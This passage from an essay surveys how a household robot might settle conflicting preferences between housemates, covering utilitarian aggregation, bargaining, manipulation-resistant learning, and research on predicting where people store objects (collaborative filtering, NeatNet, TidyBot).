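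However, ownership is a poor guide to who should decide about the shelf. Ana may have paid for the robot while Ben pays most of the rent, and the owner of a care robot may be an insurer or a daughter in another city. Obeying whoever gave the latest order avoids the question of ownership, but then whoever was last in the kitchen decides about the shelf. The best defence of letting the owner decide is probably that the rule settles only who decides. Ana can still tell the robot to store the glasses Ben's way on some days, and if she is considerate, she will. That may be good enough for many couples, but it doesn't protect someone whose housemate is inconsiderate.

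### Adding up what both people want

The robot could instead count both of them. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under fairly weak assumptions, there is only one way to do it. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, set out the theorem for lotteries, such as a 70% chance of finding the glasses upside down and a 30% chance of finding them upright. It assumes that Ana and Ben each rank lotteries consistently enough for a numerical score on every outcome to represent their preferences, so that a lottery is worth its average score. It assumes the same of the robot. Finally, if both people like one lottery at least as much as another, the robot must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher if one of them likes it more. The robot's score must then be

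*U*(robot) = *w*(Ana) × *U*(Ana) + *w*(Ben) × *U*(Ben) + constant

with both weights above zero. None of the assumptions mentions adding. The sum appears because everyone's score for a 50:50 gamble lies halfway between the scores of its two outcomes, which leaves only straight-line ways of combining Ana's score with Ben's.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A robot that gives Ana a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 0.001 satisfies every assumption, but in practice it almost always does what Ana prefers. Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should use equal weights.

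A social welfare function is a rule that turns several people's satisfaction into a single score. Utilitarians favour the plain sum. An egalitarian alternative, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. A third rule, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies people's gains over what each would have if they failed to agree. Researchers have used such functions to score robots that serve simulated users.

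The three rules can lead to different choices even about glasses. The scores in the table are invented. A score of 0 stands for leaving the glasses on the draining rack, which is what happens if Ana and Ben can't agree.

| Where the glasses go | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down, high shelf | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Upside down, low shelf | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
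| Right way up, low shelf | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

If the robot maximises the sum of Ana's and Ben's scores, it puts the glasses on the high shelf, because Ana cares so much about having them there. If it maximises the lower of the two scores, it puts them on the low shelf the right way up. If it maximises the product, it puts them on the low shelf upside down, which is neither person's favourite. Compared with the high shelf, this triples Ben's score and lowers Ana's by only 30%.

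Each rule also has a drawback. The worst-off rule would still choose the last row if Ana's 7 were a 700, because it ignores what she gives up once Ben has the lower score. The product depends on how badly each person needs an agreement. Suppose leaving the glasses on the rack would bother Ben 10 points more than the table assumes. His gains become 11, 13 and 14, the products become 110, 91 and 56, and the robot should now store everything Ana's way. Ben gets less because he has more to lose if they don't agree. That may predict fairly well how two people would bargain, but it is a strange reason for a household robot to favor Ana.

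Maximizing the sum can be unfair over time. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if two people want the same indivisible thing equally, giving it to one of them outright produces the same sum as tossing a coin for it, yet the coin toss seems fairer. A household robot would face this case every day. If Ana and Ben care equally about a shelf, a robot that maximizes the sum has no reason to alternate between them and could side with Ana for years. One can answer that if Ben minds always losing, his scores should include that.

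Affection causes a different problem, which Russell shows with a simple model. Each person's total is their own well-being plus a "caring factor" times the other person's. If Ben's factor for Ana is 0.5 and hers for him is 0, the two totals add up to 1.5 times Ana's well-being plus 1 times Ben's. A robot that maximizes this sum will favor Ana, so Ben, the more considerate of the two, loses the shelf more often. Russell notes that Ben is content with this in the model because he cares about Ana, and that the model would need another term to represent resentment. People who share a kitchen probably feel some contentment and some resentment.

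### How much one of Ben's points is worth

These sums count a point for Ana and a point for Ben as equal, although Ben's behaviour doesn't determine the scale of his scores. If all of Ben's scores are multiplied by five, the sums become 15, 22 and 24, so the utilitarian robot switches from the first row of the table to the last. The lower score in each row becomes 5, 7 and 4, so the worst-off rule switches from the last row to the middle one. Only the product rule still ranks the rows in the same order.

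Some economists have concluded that no scale is the right one. William Stanley Jevons thought in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone being able to tell, and Kenneth Arrow held that comparing utility between people has no meaning. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) points out that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they wonder which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. They often get it wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless.

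Harsanyi also separated two kinds of comparison. Using the sum requires comparing differences, such as whether Ben gains more from the low shelf than Ana loses. The worst-off rule requires comparing levels, such as whether Ben is worse off overall than Ana. A robot might be able to judge the difference, since it can see that Ben can't reach the high shelf. It is much less clear how it would find out which of them has the worse life, or whether they would want it to try.

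Russell is also optimistic about comparing how strongly people prefer things. He suspects that their scales differ, but rarely by very large factors, and suggests measuring two people's preferences against something they have in roughly equal amounts, such as time. The robot could ask how many minutes of drying dishes each would do to get their way. This is better than nothing, but if Ben works long hours, his minutes are scarcer than Ana's, so he will seem to care less.

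Karni and Weymark take another approach, choosing a scale that they describe as a normative judgement. It sets each person's best outcome at 1 and their worst at 0, which treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't. They then require that if two people have opposed preferences of equal strength on this scale, and everyone else is indifferent, the two options count as equally good. Together with Harsanyi's assumptions, this gives everyone's preferences equal weight. Their approach also addresses an older objection, by Amartya Sen and Weymark himself, that the numbers in Harsanyi's theorem represent choices among lotteries and need not measure well-being.

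On this scale, Ana's scores in the table become 1, 0.5 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.67 and 1. The totals are 1, 1.17 and 1, so the compromise in the middle row wins. But adding an option that nobody would pick, such as storing the glasses in the cellar, can change the result. If Ana scores the cellar −90 and Ben scores it 1, Ana's range becomes so wide that her scores for the original options become 1, 0.97 and 0.94. Ben's scores don't change, so the last row wins with 1.94. Ana's strong dislike of the cellar has led the robot to choose her least favorite of the original options.

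### When Ana and Ben expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how the world will turn out, an assumption Russell calls crucial and unstated. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens without it, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, developed the result. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging the policies by their own beliefs.

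In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them scores a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights on the two people's scores can carry it out. Their general theorem says that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if the robot always maximises

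*w*(Ana) × *P*(Ana) × *E*(Ana) + *w*(Ben) × *P*(Ben) × *E*(Ben)

for some starting weights *w*. Here *P* is the probability that each person's original beliefs gave to everything the robot has since observed, and *E* is the score that each person's beliefs lead them to expect from the robot's next choice. Whoever predicted events better gains weight.

Suppose Ana and Ben begin with equal weights, and Ana expects guests on 60% of evenings and Ben on 30%. Each evening with guests doubles Ana's weight relative to Ben's, so after five in a row her weight is 32 times his. The robot should then follow her wishes about everything, including which way up the glasses go, even though her success at predicting guests is irrelevant to how the glasses are placed.

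Critch and Russell suggest that families might find a shared team of domestic robots more attractive if it worked this way, since everybody expects to come out ahead. They can't all be right, because the bet produces a total of 30 points whatever colour the cake is, while the split produces 40. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. The theorem also assumes that they have already listened to each other's reasons and still disagree, and that they leave the robot alone afterwards. Critch and Russell acknowledge that people usually stay around, and Ben may well want to renegotiate by the fifth evening. The rule seems least acceptable where a robot cares for someone with dementia, because each wrong prediction would reduce that person's influence over their own kitchen.

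A milder version of the idea looks more useful at home. In *Human Compatible*, one child wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, while another wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. The robot can promise the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, and both children are happy. A household robot could likewise promise to put the glasses within reach on evenings when guests come and out of the way on other evenings.

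### People who exaggerate

If the robot weighs Ana's wishes against Ben's, each of them has a reason to mislead it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) modelled this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot tries to help one person while unsure what that person wants, and the person gains nothing by deceiving it. With several people, or "principals", the robot maximises a social welfare function of everybody's rewards, while each person tries to maximise their own.

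A common form of inverse reinforcement learning pools people's demonstrations and finds a policy whose average results match theirs. Suppose that Ana wants the glasses at 100 cm and Ben wants them at 120 cm. If both are honest, the robot puts them at 110 cm. But if Ben demonstrates 140 cm, the average is 120 cm, which is what he wants. Once Ana notices, she can demonstrate 60 cm to bring it back to 100 cm. Ben then needs to demonstrate 180 cm, and this can continue until they reach the limits of the cupboard. In a simulated grid world, Fickinger and colleagues computed one person's best demonstration against two different partners. Honesty was best when the partner's aims overlapped with that person's, but misleading the robot worked better when the partner cared only about something the person didn't value at all. The people were simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show that real people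 would mislead a robot at home, although exaggerating a preference is an easy strategy to think of.

Changing the rule can't remove the problem in every case. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that if nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting their preferences, then the rule either allows only two possible outcomes, or leaves the choice to one person, or picks at random between rules of these two kinds. Ana has no reason to deceive a robot that obeys only her, which is an argument for the loyal robot that Russell doesn't make. But the theorem assumes that people may have any preferences. For something like height, where each person has one ideal and likes other heights less the further they are from it, the robot can avoid the problem by always using the lower of the two heights requested. Ana then gets 100 cm by being honest, and Ben can't raise it by exaggerating. This rule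 always favours the shorter person, which may be an advantage when the task involves shelves.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up with the same main title, proposed a different remedy, which is to learn from demonstrations that have consequences for the person giving them. If Ben puts the glasses at 140 cm while he is actually tidying up, he has to reach up there for his next drink. They model him as choosing the demonstration that maximises

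β × (his reward from the demonstration) + (his expected reward from the robot's later work)

and prove that if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, then nobody gains from lying once β is greater than *M*. Smaller values help somewhat. In a vote among three options by three people, a third of a voter's possible preferences give them an opportunity to manipulate the result when β is 0, and a ninth when β is 1.

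A household robot is unlikely to meet the condition for the full guarantee. If rewards go up to 10, Ben's own tidying has to matter to him more than ten times as much as the robot's later work. If the robot learns in one afternoon and then puts glasses away for years, his tidying will matter far less than that. A robot that kept learning from chores people do anyway would come closer, because each time people exaggerated, they would have to do their own chores in a way they liked less.

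Even honest demonstrations may show the robot only what each person likes best. That is enough when it serves one person, but Fickinger and colleagues show that with two it can leave the robot permanently short of the best total. Ana will always demonstrate the first row of the table and Ben the last, so the robot never learns that both find the middle row tolerable. Their solution is for the robot to let people take turns choosing but refuse to carry out anything the same person has chosen before, so that they gradually reveal their full rankings. Ana probably wouldn't put up with these refusals. Asking her for her second choice would be simpler, though it would give her another chance to exaggerate.

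### Voting and arguing

Social choice theory is the study of how groups should make decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that AI developers should draw on it when deciding which people give feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it. A later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), describes research identifying conditions under which current training methods provably violate the theory's axioms, which are formal requirements for a good decision rule.

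Voting theory helps less with two people, because one vote each produces a tie whenever they disagree. The question of who gives feedback is more useful, since someone has to decide whether the robot should also listen to Ben's eight-year-old, the cleaner, or a friend staying for a month. The kind of feedback matters too. If Ana and Ben can veto options as well as rank them, Ben can rule out the high shelf because he can't reach it, without having to claim that he cares more than Ana does.

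Votes also leave out people's reasons. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that weighs reasons. Each option and each reason starts with a base score τ between 0 and 1, and reasons can support or attack an option or another reason. For each item, the robot adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get a balance *E*. The item's final strength is

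τ + (1 − τ) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²) if *E* is positive, and τ − τ × *E*² / (1 + *E*²) otherwise

and the robot chooses the strongest option.

In the example, a robot tests how frail an older person is. The caregiver wants it to repeat any test that goes wrong, because patients often misunderstand a test at first and deserve a second chance. The care recipient doesn't want to repeat anything, because they are short of time. Every base score is 0.5. Two reasons support repeating and one attacks it, so *E* is 0.5 and the strength of "repeat" is 0.6. For "don't repeat", the signs are reversed and the strength is 0.4. Then the person loses their balance, and the robot adds its own reason against repeating, the risk of falling. The loss of balance raises the strength of that reason to 0.6. *E* for "repeat" falls to −0.1, and "don't repeat" becomes the stronger option, at 0.505 to 0.495.

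With this method, Ana and Ben could see exactly which reasons decided the matter and correct them, which they can't do with a neural network. The robot can also contribute facts that neither of them mentioned. But the formula favors whoever gives more reasons. If Ana offers two reasons for upside-down glasses (they collect less dust and look tidier) and Ben offers one against (the rims touch the shelf), she wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If he thinks of a second reason, they tie, and if he thinks of a third, he wins. He could even split one reason into three. The formula also doesn't prevent people from overstating how much a reason matters. In a second example, a caregiver who doesn't want to repeat tests because of a busy schedule rates that reason at 0.9, which outweighs the care recipient's 0.7 for accuracy. After patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the rating to 0.6 and the decision flips, but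 a less honest caregiver could have left it at 0.9. Civit and colleagues suggest that a future version could try to detect manipulation.

Civit and colleagues also ran the method on every combination of reasons. When the caregiver wanted to repeat and the care recipient didn't, the robot chose to repeat in 13.4% of 262,144 combinations. Without the reasons about falling, it did so in 39.2% of the remaining 8,192. Much of the robot's apparent judgement therefore comes from how the designers connected the risk of falling to the two options. These are percentages of combinations, not of people, and nobody has yet tried the system on a real disagreement. They also warn that giving a caregiver's health arguments higher base scores might improve decisions but could systematically override what the care recipient wants.

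### What a good helper would do

Perhaps the robot shouldn't aim to satisfy anyone's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system with a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role. For a general assistant, this means following the ideal of a good assistant rather than an individual's preferences. Preferences still matter as evidence of those standards. For example, when people rate a chatbot's answers for harmlessness, their ratings help developers approximate the standard of harmlessness they are aiming for.

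This describes human helpers rather well. A good housekeeper who works for a couple avoids secretly favouring the person who pays, asks before moving somebody's things, and leaves the cupboard alone while the couple are arguing, all without calculating whose wish is stronger. A robot could follow the same norms without comparing utilities, and Ana could not gain much by exaggerating her preferences. A robot built on a general language model may have learned such norms from text, though researchers have only begun to test how current models choose when household members' values conflict.

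Norms may not cover which way up a glass goes. A good housekeeper would ask, and if Ana and Ben gave different answers, the housekeeper would have the same problem as the robot. People also disagree about what the role involves. For a long time, a good servant was one who obeyed the head of the household, which leads back to loyal AI. Domestic robots don't yet have settled norms of their own, so somebody has to write them, and that person's habits can be mistaken for standards, much as a habit shared by everyone in the training data can be mistaken for a requirement.

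For Russell, by contrast, moral rules are useful because nobody can work out every consequence from scratch, just as sailors take a ready-made almanac to sea. On that view, the robot should drop a rule when following it clearly makes things worse for the people concerned. Suppose that Ana and Ben both like to leave the washing-up until morning, but the standard for good housekeepers is to do it at night. The robot should surely leave it until morning. Defenders of norms can agree, since a good helper presumably respects how people run their own home, but then the robot still needs to know their preferences.

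### Limits that protect other people

A more modest proposal lets people have what they want within limits. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tiers for language models, which carry over easily to robots. National or international rules set restrictions that nobody can switch off. The company that provides the system may add restrictions or requirements. Within both, each user adapts the system to their own taste. For a kitchen robot, the law might forbid leaving a knife where a small child can reach it, and the manufacturer might forbid stacking glasses near the edge of a shelf. Ana could then choose whether the robot puts the glasses away upright or upside down.

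Limits deal well with the cases that worried Russell, provided that they hold. A robot that may not deceive people or interfere with other people's property can be loyal to Ana but can't delay a plane for her. Russell doubts that such limits would hold, because a capable machine will find ways around a list of prohibitions. Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism also sets a limit, by leaving malice and envy out of the sum. If Ana wanted the high shelf *because* Ben can't reach it, her wish would not be counted. Russell thinks it reasonable for designers to intervene cautiously here, but notes that envy can be hard to tell apart from caring only a little about others.

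The framework doesn't settle ordinary disagreements, such as how to store Ana and Ben's glasses. Ana and Ben are both users, both ways of storing the glasses are safe and legal, and the framework has no tier for a household. Limits can guarantee Ben a glass he can reach, but they don't determine whose habit the robot should follow beyond that.

Kirk and colleagues also argue that systems trained on a few people's feedback are already personalised to those people rather than to the user. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one dataset, roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the feedback, and in another, five contractors supplied half. A robot with factory settings learned from a handful of demonstrators is likewise personalised to them, so Ben may mistake the habit of somebody like Ana for a neutral default.

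Personalising the robot also has drawbacks. Kirk and colleagues list the effort of giving feedback and the risk of profiling, where a system makes assumptions about people based on the group they seem to belong to. Russell describes almost the same thing as an advantage. In his example, robots that have encountered members of the Green Party in Berkeley can predict that the next Green household is more likely to be vegetarian, and correct themselves if it isn't. Whether this is helpful or presumptuous seems to depend on how quickly the robot corrects a wrong guess.

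### If Ana and Ben have separate kitchens

Much of the argument disappears if Ben moves out and each of them has their own kitchen and robot. Under the sum, the worst-off rule and the product alike, each person now gets their favourite row of the table, because improving one person's kitchen no longer makes the other's worse. There is no need to compare Ana's points with Ben's. Neither person has a reason to exaggerate, unless the manufacturer pools their data to set the defaults for both. There is also no shared decision in which the better forecaster's preferences could come to count for more.

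The caregiver and care recipient in the case studied by Civit and colleagues presumably live apart, but they still have to agree on one test, so the question of whose preferences to follow remains. Neighbours who have to put up with a noisy robot at night are in a similar position. Russell's complaint about loyal machines and the case for legal limits therefore still apply to people with separate homes.

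Two homes can also share a robot. Russell gives the example of one that belongs to vegetarians and never cooks meat for them. If the meat-eaters next door borrow it for a dinner party, it will cook meat there, with its owners' permission. But if the vegetarians are having friends round on the same evening, someone has to decide which household gets the robot.

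## Data on where people put things, and how well one home predicts another

If Ben has his own kitchen, the robot can do everything his way once it knows what his way is. Until then it has to guess, and how good a guess it can make from other people depends on how much people differ. For the placement of objects, researchers have tried to measure this, mostly by asking people on the internet to sort groceries, crockery and toys. (Preferences about movement are hard to collect that way, and laboratory studies cover them better.)

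### How far people agree

For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) hired 372 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs to judge where 268 kinds of object might be found in a house. Participants were shown an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen. They sorted every surface and piece of furniture in the room into places where the object belongs in a tidy house, places where it gets left in a messy one, and places where nobody would expect to find it. Ten people judged each combination of object and room, and all the participants together spent 1,633 hours on the task.

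Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which usually means a kappa between 0.2 and 0.6. People agreed most about where to put sports equipment, tools and stationery, and least about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which may go in a cabinet, on a shelf, on the counter or in the fridge.

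People probably agree less than this about their own homes. Before calculating kappa, the researchers kept only the eight answers out of ten that agreed best, which removed some of the disagreement they were measuring. The instructions also asked where an object is likely to go in a clean house, so someone who keeps their medicines in the fridge may have known that most people don't and answered accordingly.

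*Housekeep* is also a test for robots, and it counts a place as correct if more than half of the annotators chose it. A robot could therefore get a perfect score while putting things where up to four in ten annotators think they don't belong. That may be acceptable as a factory default, but it doesn't help Ben if he agrees with the minority.

People also vary from one day to the next. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces PARSEC, a dataset from 72 online workers who each arranged six sets of objects in the same pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. The researchers compared five people's fridges with two they had filled themselves by fixed rules, such as putting produce on the middle shelf. The people were less consistent with themselves than the rules were, and some pairs of people were much more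 alike than others. In the hierarchical model, this means σ is not small, so a robot that sees Ben put the peanut butter on the top shelf once can't assume he will put it there next time.

### Collaborative filtering: filling in a table

Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, borrowed a method that online shops use to recommend products. They asked 1,284 people whether they would put pairs of groceries, drawn from a list of 22, on the same shelf. "No" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Asking about pairs avoids the problem that homes have different numbers of shelves. The 37,597 answers filled about 16% of a table with a row for each of 179 pairs and a column for each person. Nearly half of the answers were "no", 29% were "maybe" and 23% were "yes".

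To fill in the rest, the program predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = *μ* + *b*(pair) + *b*(person) + *s*(pair) · *t*(person)

Here *μ* is the average of all the answers. The second term corrects for the pair's popularity, which is high for pepper and spices and low for cereal and vinegar. The third corrects for how readily the person says yes. In the last term, *s* and *t* are lists of three numbers each, which the program multiplies entry by entry and adds up. This last step is the factorisation, which turns a huge table of leftover differences into the product of two much smaller tables, one for pairs and one for people. The program fits all these numbers together to minimise the squared errors on the known answers plus a small penalty for large numbers.

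Nobody tells the program what the three numbers stand for. But the pair pasta and tomato sauce ended up close to the pair pancakes and maple syrup, so one of the tastes it found is probably for keeping together things that people eat together. The first two terms of the sum are the same for everyone and the last two are personal, so the sum is another way to separate what is shared from what is personal. The penalty is part of the convention for making that split.

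When Ben arrives, the program can leave the numbers for the pairs alone and work out only his. Suppose, with invented figures and one taste instead of three, that *μ* is 0.4 and the survey has produced these values:

| Pair | *b*(pair) | *s*(pair) | Prediction for someone with *b* and *t* of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and tomato sauce | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pasta and rice | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pancakes and maple syrup | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

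All three predictions are closest to "maybe". Ben says yes to the first pair and no to the second. Only a *b* of 0 and a *t* of 1 fit both answers exactly, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0. His prediction for pancakes and maple syrup is then 0.8, which rounds to "yes", although he has said nothing about either. (The penalty would pull his numbers part of the way back towards zero, much as the hierarchical model pulled his shelf height towards the mean.)

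To choose which questions to ask a new user, Abdo and colleagues sorted the pairs into groups with similar *s* and asked about one pair from each group. They measured accuracy with the F-score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls both when the program wrongly predicts "yes" and when it misses a real "yes". Averaged over the three possible answers, the F-score was 0.60 with eight of a person's ratings, 0.62 with twelve and 0.63 with twenty. When they picked the questions at random, they needed at least twelve to reach 0.60. Predicting the average rating for each pair for everybody scored about 0.45, however many questions the person had answered.

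For these groceries, the average of other people's answers matched a person's own answer exactly about 50% of the time. Collaborative filtering, given twelve of the person's own answers, raised that to 65%. With either method, about 2.5% of predictions were a yes for a no or the reverse. The average made few of these errors because it often predicted "maybe", but for the same reason it found only 19% of the pairs that people did want together, compared with 49% for collaborative filtering.

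The method needs data from many other people. Predictions for new users kept improving as the survey grew, and the shortcut of keeping the pairs' numbers fixed did not reduce accuracy once the program had learned them from about 750 users. That is far more than the 51 people who were enough for a decent estimate of τ in the theory, but the program has to learn how tastes for 179 pairs relate to one another, and each person had answered only about 30 questions.

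### Objects nobody has rated

If no one has rated salt, the table has no numbers for it. In *Learning Organizational Principles in Human Environments*, Schuster, Jain and colleagues (2012) had already used standard classification methods to infer where a new object belongs from how a kitchen is organised. They reached average accuracies of at least 79% in all their scenarios, and found that it helped a lot to know how close two objects are in a hierarchy of concepts.

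Abdo and colleagues took their hierarchies from the grocery sections of Amazon, Walmart and Target. They defined the similarity of two products as the depth of the closest category that contains both, divided by the average depth of the products. In one hierarchy, canned corn is three levels below "Groceries" and canned tuna is two levels below. The closest category they share, "Canned Foods", is one level below, so their similarity is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

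To predict whether Ben wants salt next to the coffee, the program starts from how similar the two are in a shop's categories. It then checks Ben's ratings for a similar item, such as pepper. If he wants pepper nearer the coffee than the shop's categories suggest, the program raises its prediction for salt. It gives the most weight to the shop whose categories best fit Ben's existing ratings. Without anyone else's ratings of the new object, the average F-score was 0.61, but the program made no predictions for bread and candy because it found nothing similar enough to them.

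### From pairs to shelves

People's pairwise answers can contradict each other. Someone may want pasta stored with rice and also with tomato sauce, but want the rice and the sauce kept apart. So the program tries to group the objects while breaking as few strong links between them as possible, and gives each group a shelf.

Abdo and colleagues had 15 people arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves, then removed some of the items and had their program put them back. It chose the wrong shelf 19% of the time when one item was missing and 41% of the time when ten were. When it used the average person's ratings instead, its error rates were 36% and 54%. With twelve items missing, and only five left to show the person's taste, the average did better than the personalised prediction, which is roughly what the hierarchical model predicts when personal data are scarce. In a trial with a real robot,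 the robot detected 15 items on the shelves and had to put away two more. The program chose the right shelf 82% of the time.

Another 15 people attempted the same puzzle for strangers. They misplaced 7% of the items when two were missing and 33% when ten were, so they did better than the program. They relied on the shelves in front of them and a general idea of how people sort food, without the program's table of 1,284 users.

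### NeatNet: a user vector from example arrangements

In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) built NeatNet, a neural network that predicts the exact positions of objects rather than just which ones share a shelf. They recruited 75 people through social media, who each spent about five minutes arranging a dining table, an office desk and some coloured shapes in a browser-based 3D simulator.

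NeatNet has two halves. The encoder takes in what objects a person has arranged and where they put them, and turns this into a user vector. The decoder takes that vector and a list of objects without positions, and predicts where the person would put each one. Training minimises

(predicted positions − real positions)² + *β* × (distance of the user vectors from a standard normal distribution)

averaged over the training users. The vector is too short to store every position, so the encoder has to record things that affect many objects at once, such as whether the person is left-handed. The second part, with its weight *β*, keeps people near a common centre, like the upper layer of the hierarchical model. Objects enter the network as numerical representations of their names, learned from a large amount of text. NeatNet can therefore place a laptop it has never seen on a desk, because the word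 is used much like "computer" and "keyboard".

Kapelyukh and Johns trained NeatNet on 67 people and had the other eight score the results for tidiness by their own standards, from 0 to 10. In one test, NeatNet had to recreate a person's own arrangement after seeing it, and it averaged 9.0 on the dining table and the desk. A method that gave everybody the same arrangement, based on typical positions among the training users, averaged 7.4. All eight people preferred NeatNet's version, but 7.4 is not a bad score for an arrangement made without any knowledge of the person. Across all the scenes, the participants gave NeatNet 8.8 and their own arrangements 8.5, so they sometimes preferred the prediction to their own work. Kapelyukh and Johns attribute this to small slips in the originals, which NeatNet smooths out using what it has learned from others.

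A harder test is closer to the question of whether Ana's way will work for Ben. NeatNet used a person's arrangement of one set of coloured shapes to predict how that person would arrange a different set. People lined up the shapes either by shape or by colour. The table compares NeatNet with some simpler methods.

| How the method arranges the new set for Ben | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
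| Puts each object at its average position across all training users | 2.2 |
| Copies one training user, chosen at random | 5.9 |
| Uses only how Ben arranged similar objects | 6.9 |
| NeatNet: combines Ben's example with what it learned from other users | 9.7 |

Copying one other person worked far better than averaging everyone, since one person's arrangement makes sense as a whole, but it still scored much lower than NeatNet. The test was small and rather artificial, with eight people sorting coloured shapes. There were two main ways to sort them, so a random stranger will often sort them the same way as Ben.

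The cutlery results show that the answer also depends on the object. When NeatNet placed a missing plate, its average error was 2.0 cm, slightly worse than the 1.6 cm from using the mean position across the training users. For a missing fork, NeatNet's average error was 1.2 cm, compared with 15 cm for the mean position. People evidently agree about where a plate goes but disagree about which side the fork belongs on. A robot could therefore safely put Ben's plate where Ana puts hers, but it would need to find out which side Ben wants his fork on.

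### TidyBot: a rule in words

Collaborative filtering and NeatNet both need many people's data before they can help one person. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a few examples typed by the user, such as that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. A language model condenses these into the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then applies it to objects the user never mentioned, such as a beige shirt.

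The language model also extracts the categories from the rule, so an image classifier only has to decide whether the thing on the floor is light or dark clothing, instead of naming it exactly. Users could teach the robot in the same way which things it may toss and which it has to put down carefully.

Wu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 96 scenarios with two to five possible places for each object. A version of GPT-3 put 91.2% of the new objects in the right place when it first wrote a rule based on examples, and 78.5% when it was given the examples but didn't write a rule. With a rule written by a human, it reached 97.5%. Using only common sense, without any examples, it placed 45.6% correctly, which is only a little better than the roughly 30% expected from random guessing.

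The real robot put away 85.0% of objects over 240 attempts. Its overhead camera missed some objects, the classifier mislabelled others, and the arm dropped or fumbled a few. None of the failures came from misunderstanding the preference, because the language model chose the right place for every object the camera located, given the category it received. This result is less impressive than it sounds because somebody had stated the preferences clearly in advance.

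TidyBot has no data from Ana's kitchen or any other user's. For Ben, it uses general knowledge learned from a huge amount of text, such as that beige is a light colour and that socks are clothes. The strangers in front of Abdo's shelves relied on similar knowledge. Knowledge of the categories people commonly use is shared across users, while the part specific to Ben is a sentence he can read and correct.

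### All three on the same people

Wu and colleagues chose the preferences in their benchmark, and people who write rules tend to write ones that can be summarised in a sentence. Ramachandruni and Chernova tested versions of all three methods on real people's arrangements from PARSEC. They used each method to predict where a person had put some objects, usually given that person's other five arrangements. They also introduced ContextSortLM, in which a language model writes rules for each earlier arrangement and merges them into a list that may give an object several acceptable places. The model then uses the list and whatever is already on the shelves to place the remaining objects.

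| Method | What it uses to predict a person's placements | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | All five earlier arrangements and the objects already in place | 59% |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions to the user | The same, summarised as one description | 53% |
| TidyBot | One earlier arrangement, picked at random | 44% |
| ConSOR | Objects already in place, after training on other people | 37% |
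| Collaborative filtering | Earlier arrangements, after training on other people | 28% |
| NeatNet | Earlier arrangements, after training on other people | 28% |

The top three methods use a language model and learned from nobody else in the dataset. But the comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage. Only about five people arranged each piece of furniture, and Ramachandruni and Chernova had to train NeatNet on each piece separately, so it could learn from only about four other people instead of 67. Collaborative filtering also had a tiny fraction of the users it was designed for. The comparison therefore suggests only that a language model is the better choice when a robot has little data from other people, as a newly released robot would.

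TidyBot's fall from 91% to 44% is more worrying. Part of the drop comes from using only one of the five available arrangements. But the language model was newer than the one in the original study, so the difficulty is presumably that people are less consistent than a benchmark's rules. ContextSortLM has the opposite weakness. It treats every placement as deliberate, so if Ben once leaves a coffee mug in the fridge by mistake, the mug may end up on his list of things that belong there. The top three methods in the table used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may do better.

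On mostly empty shelves, every method was better at working out which objects belong together than at choosing the right shelf for them. Ramachandruni and Chernova think this is likely because the methods draw on general knowledge about which objects are similar, and they note that people also tend to agree strongly about this. If so, how Ana groups objects is a better guide to Ben's kitchen than which shelves she puts them on. He probably wants the glasses together too, but may want them on a different shelf.

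### Learning from one person at a time

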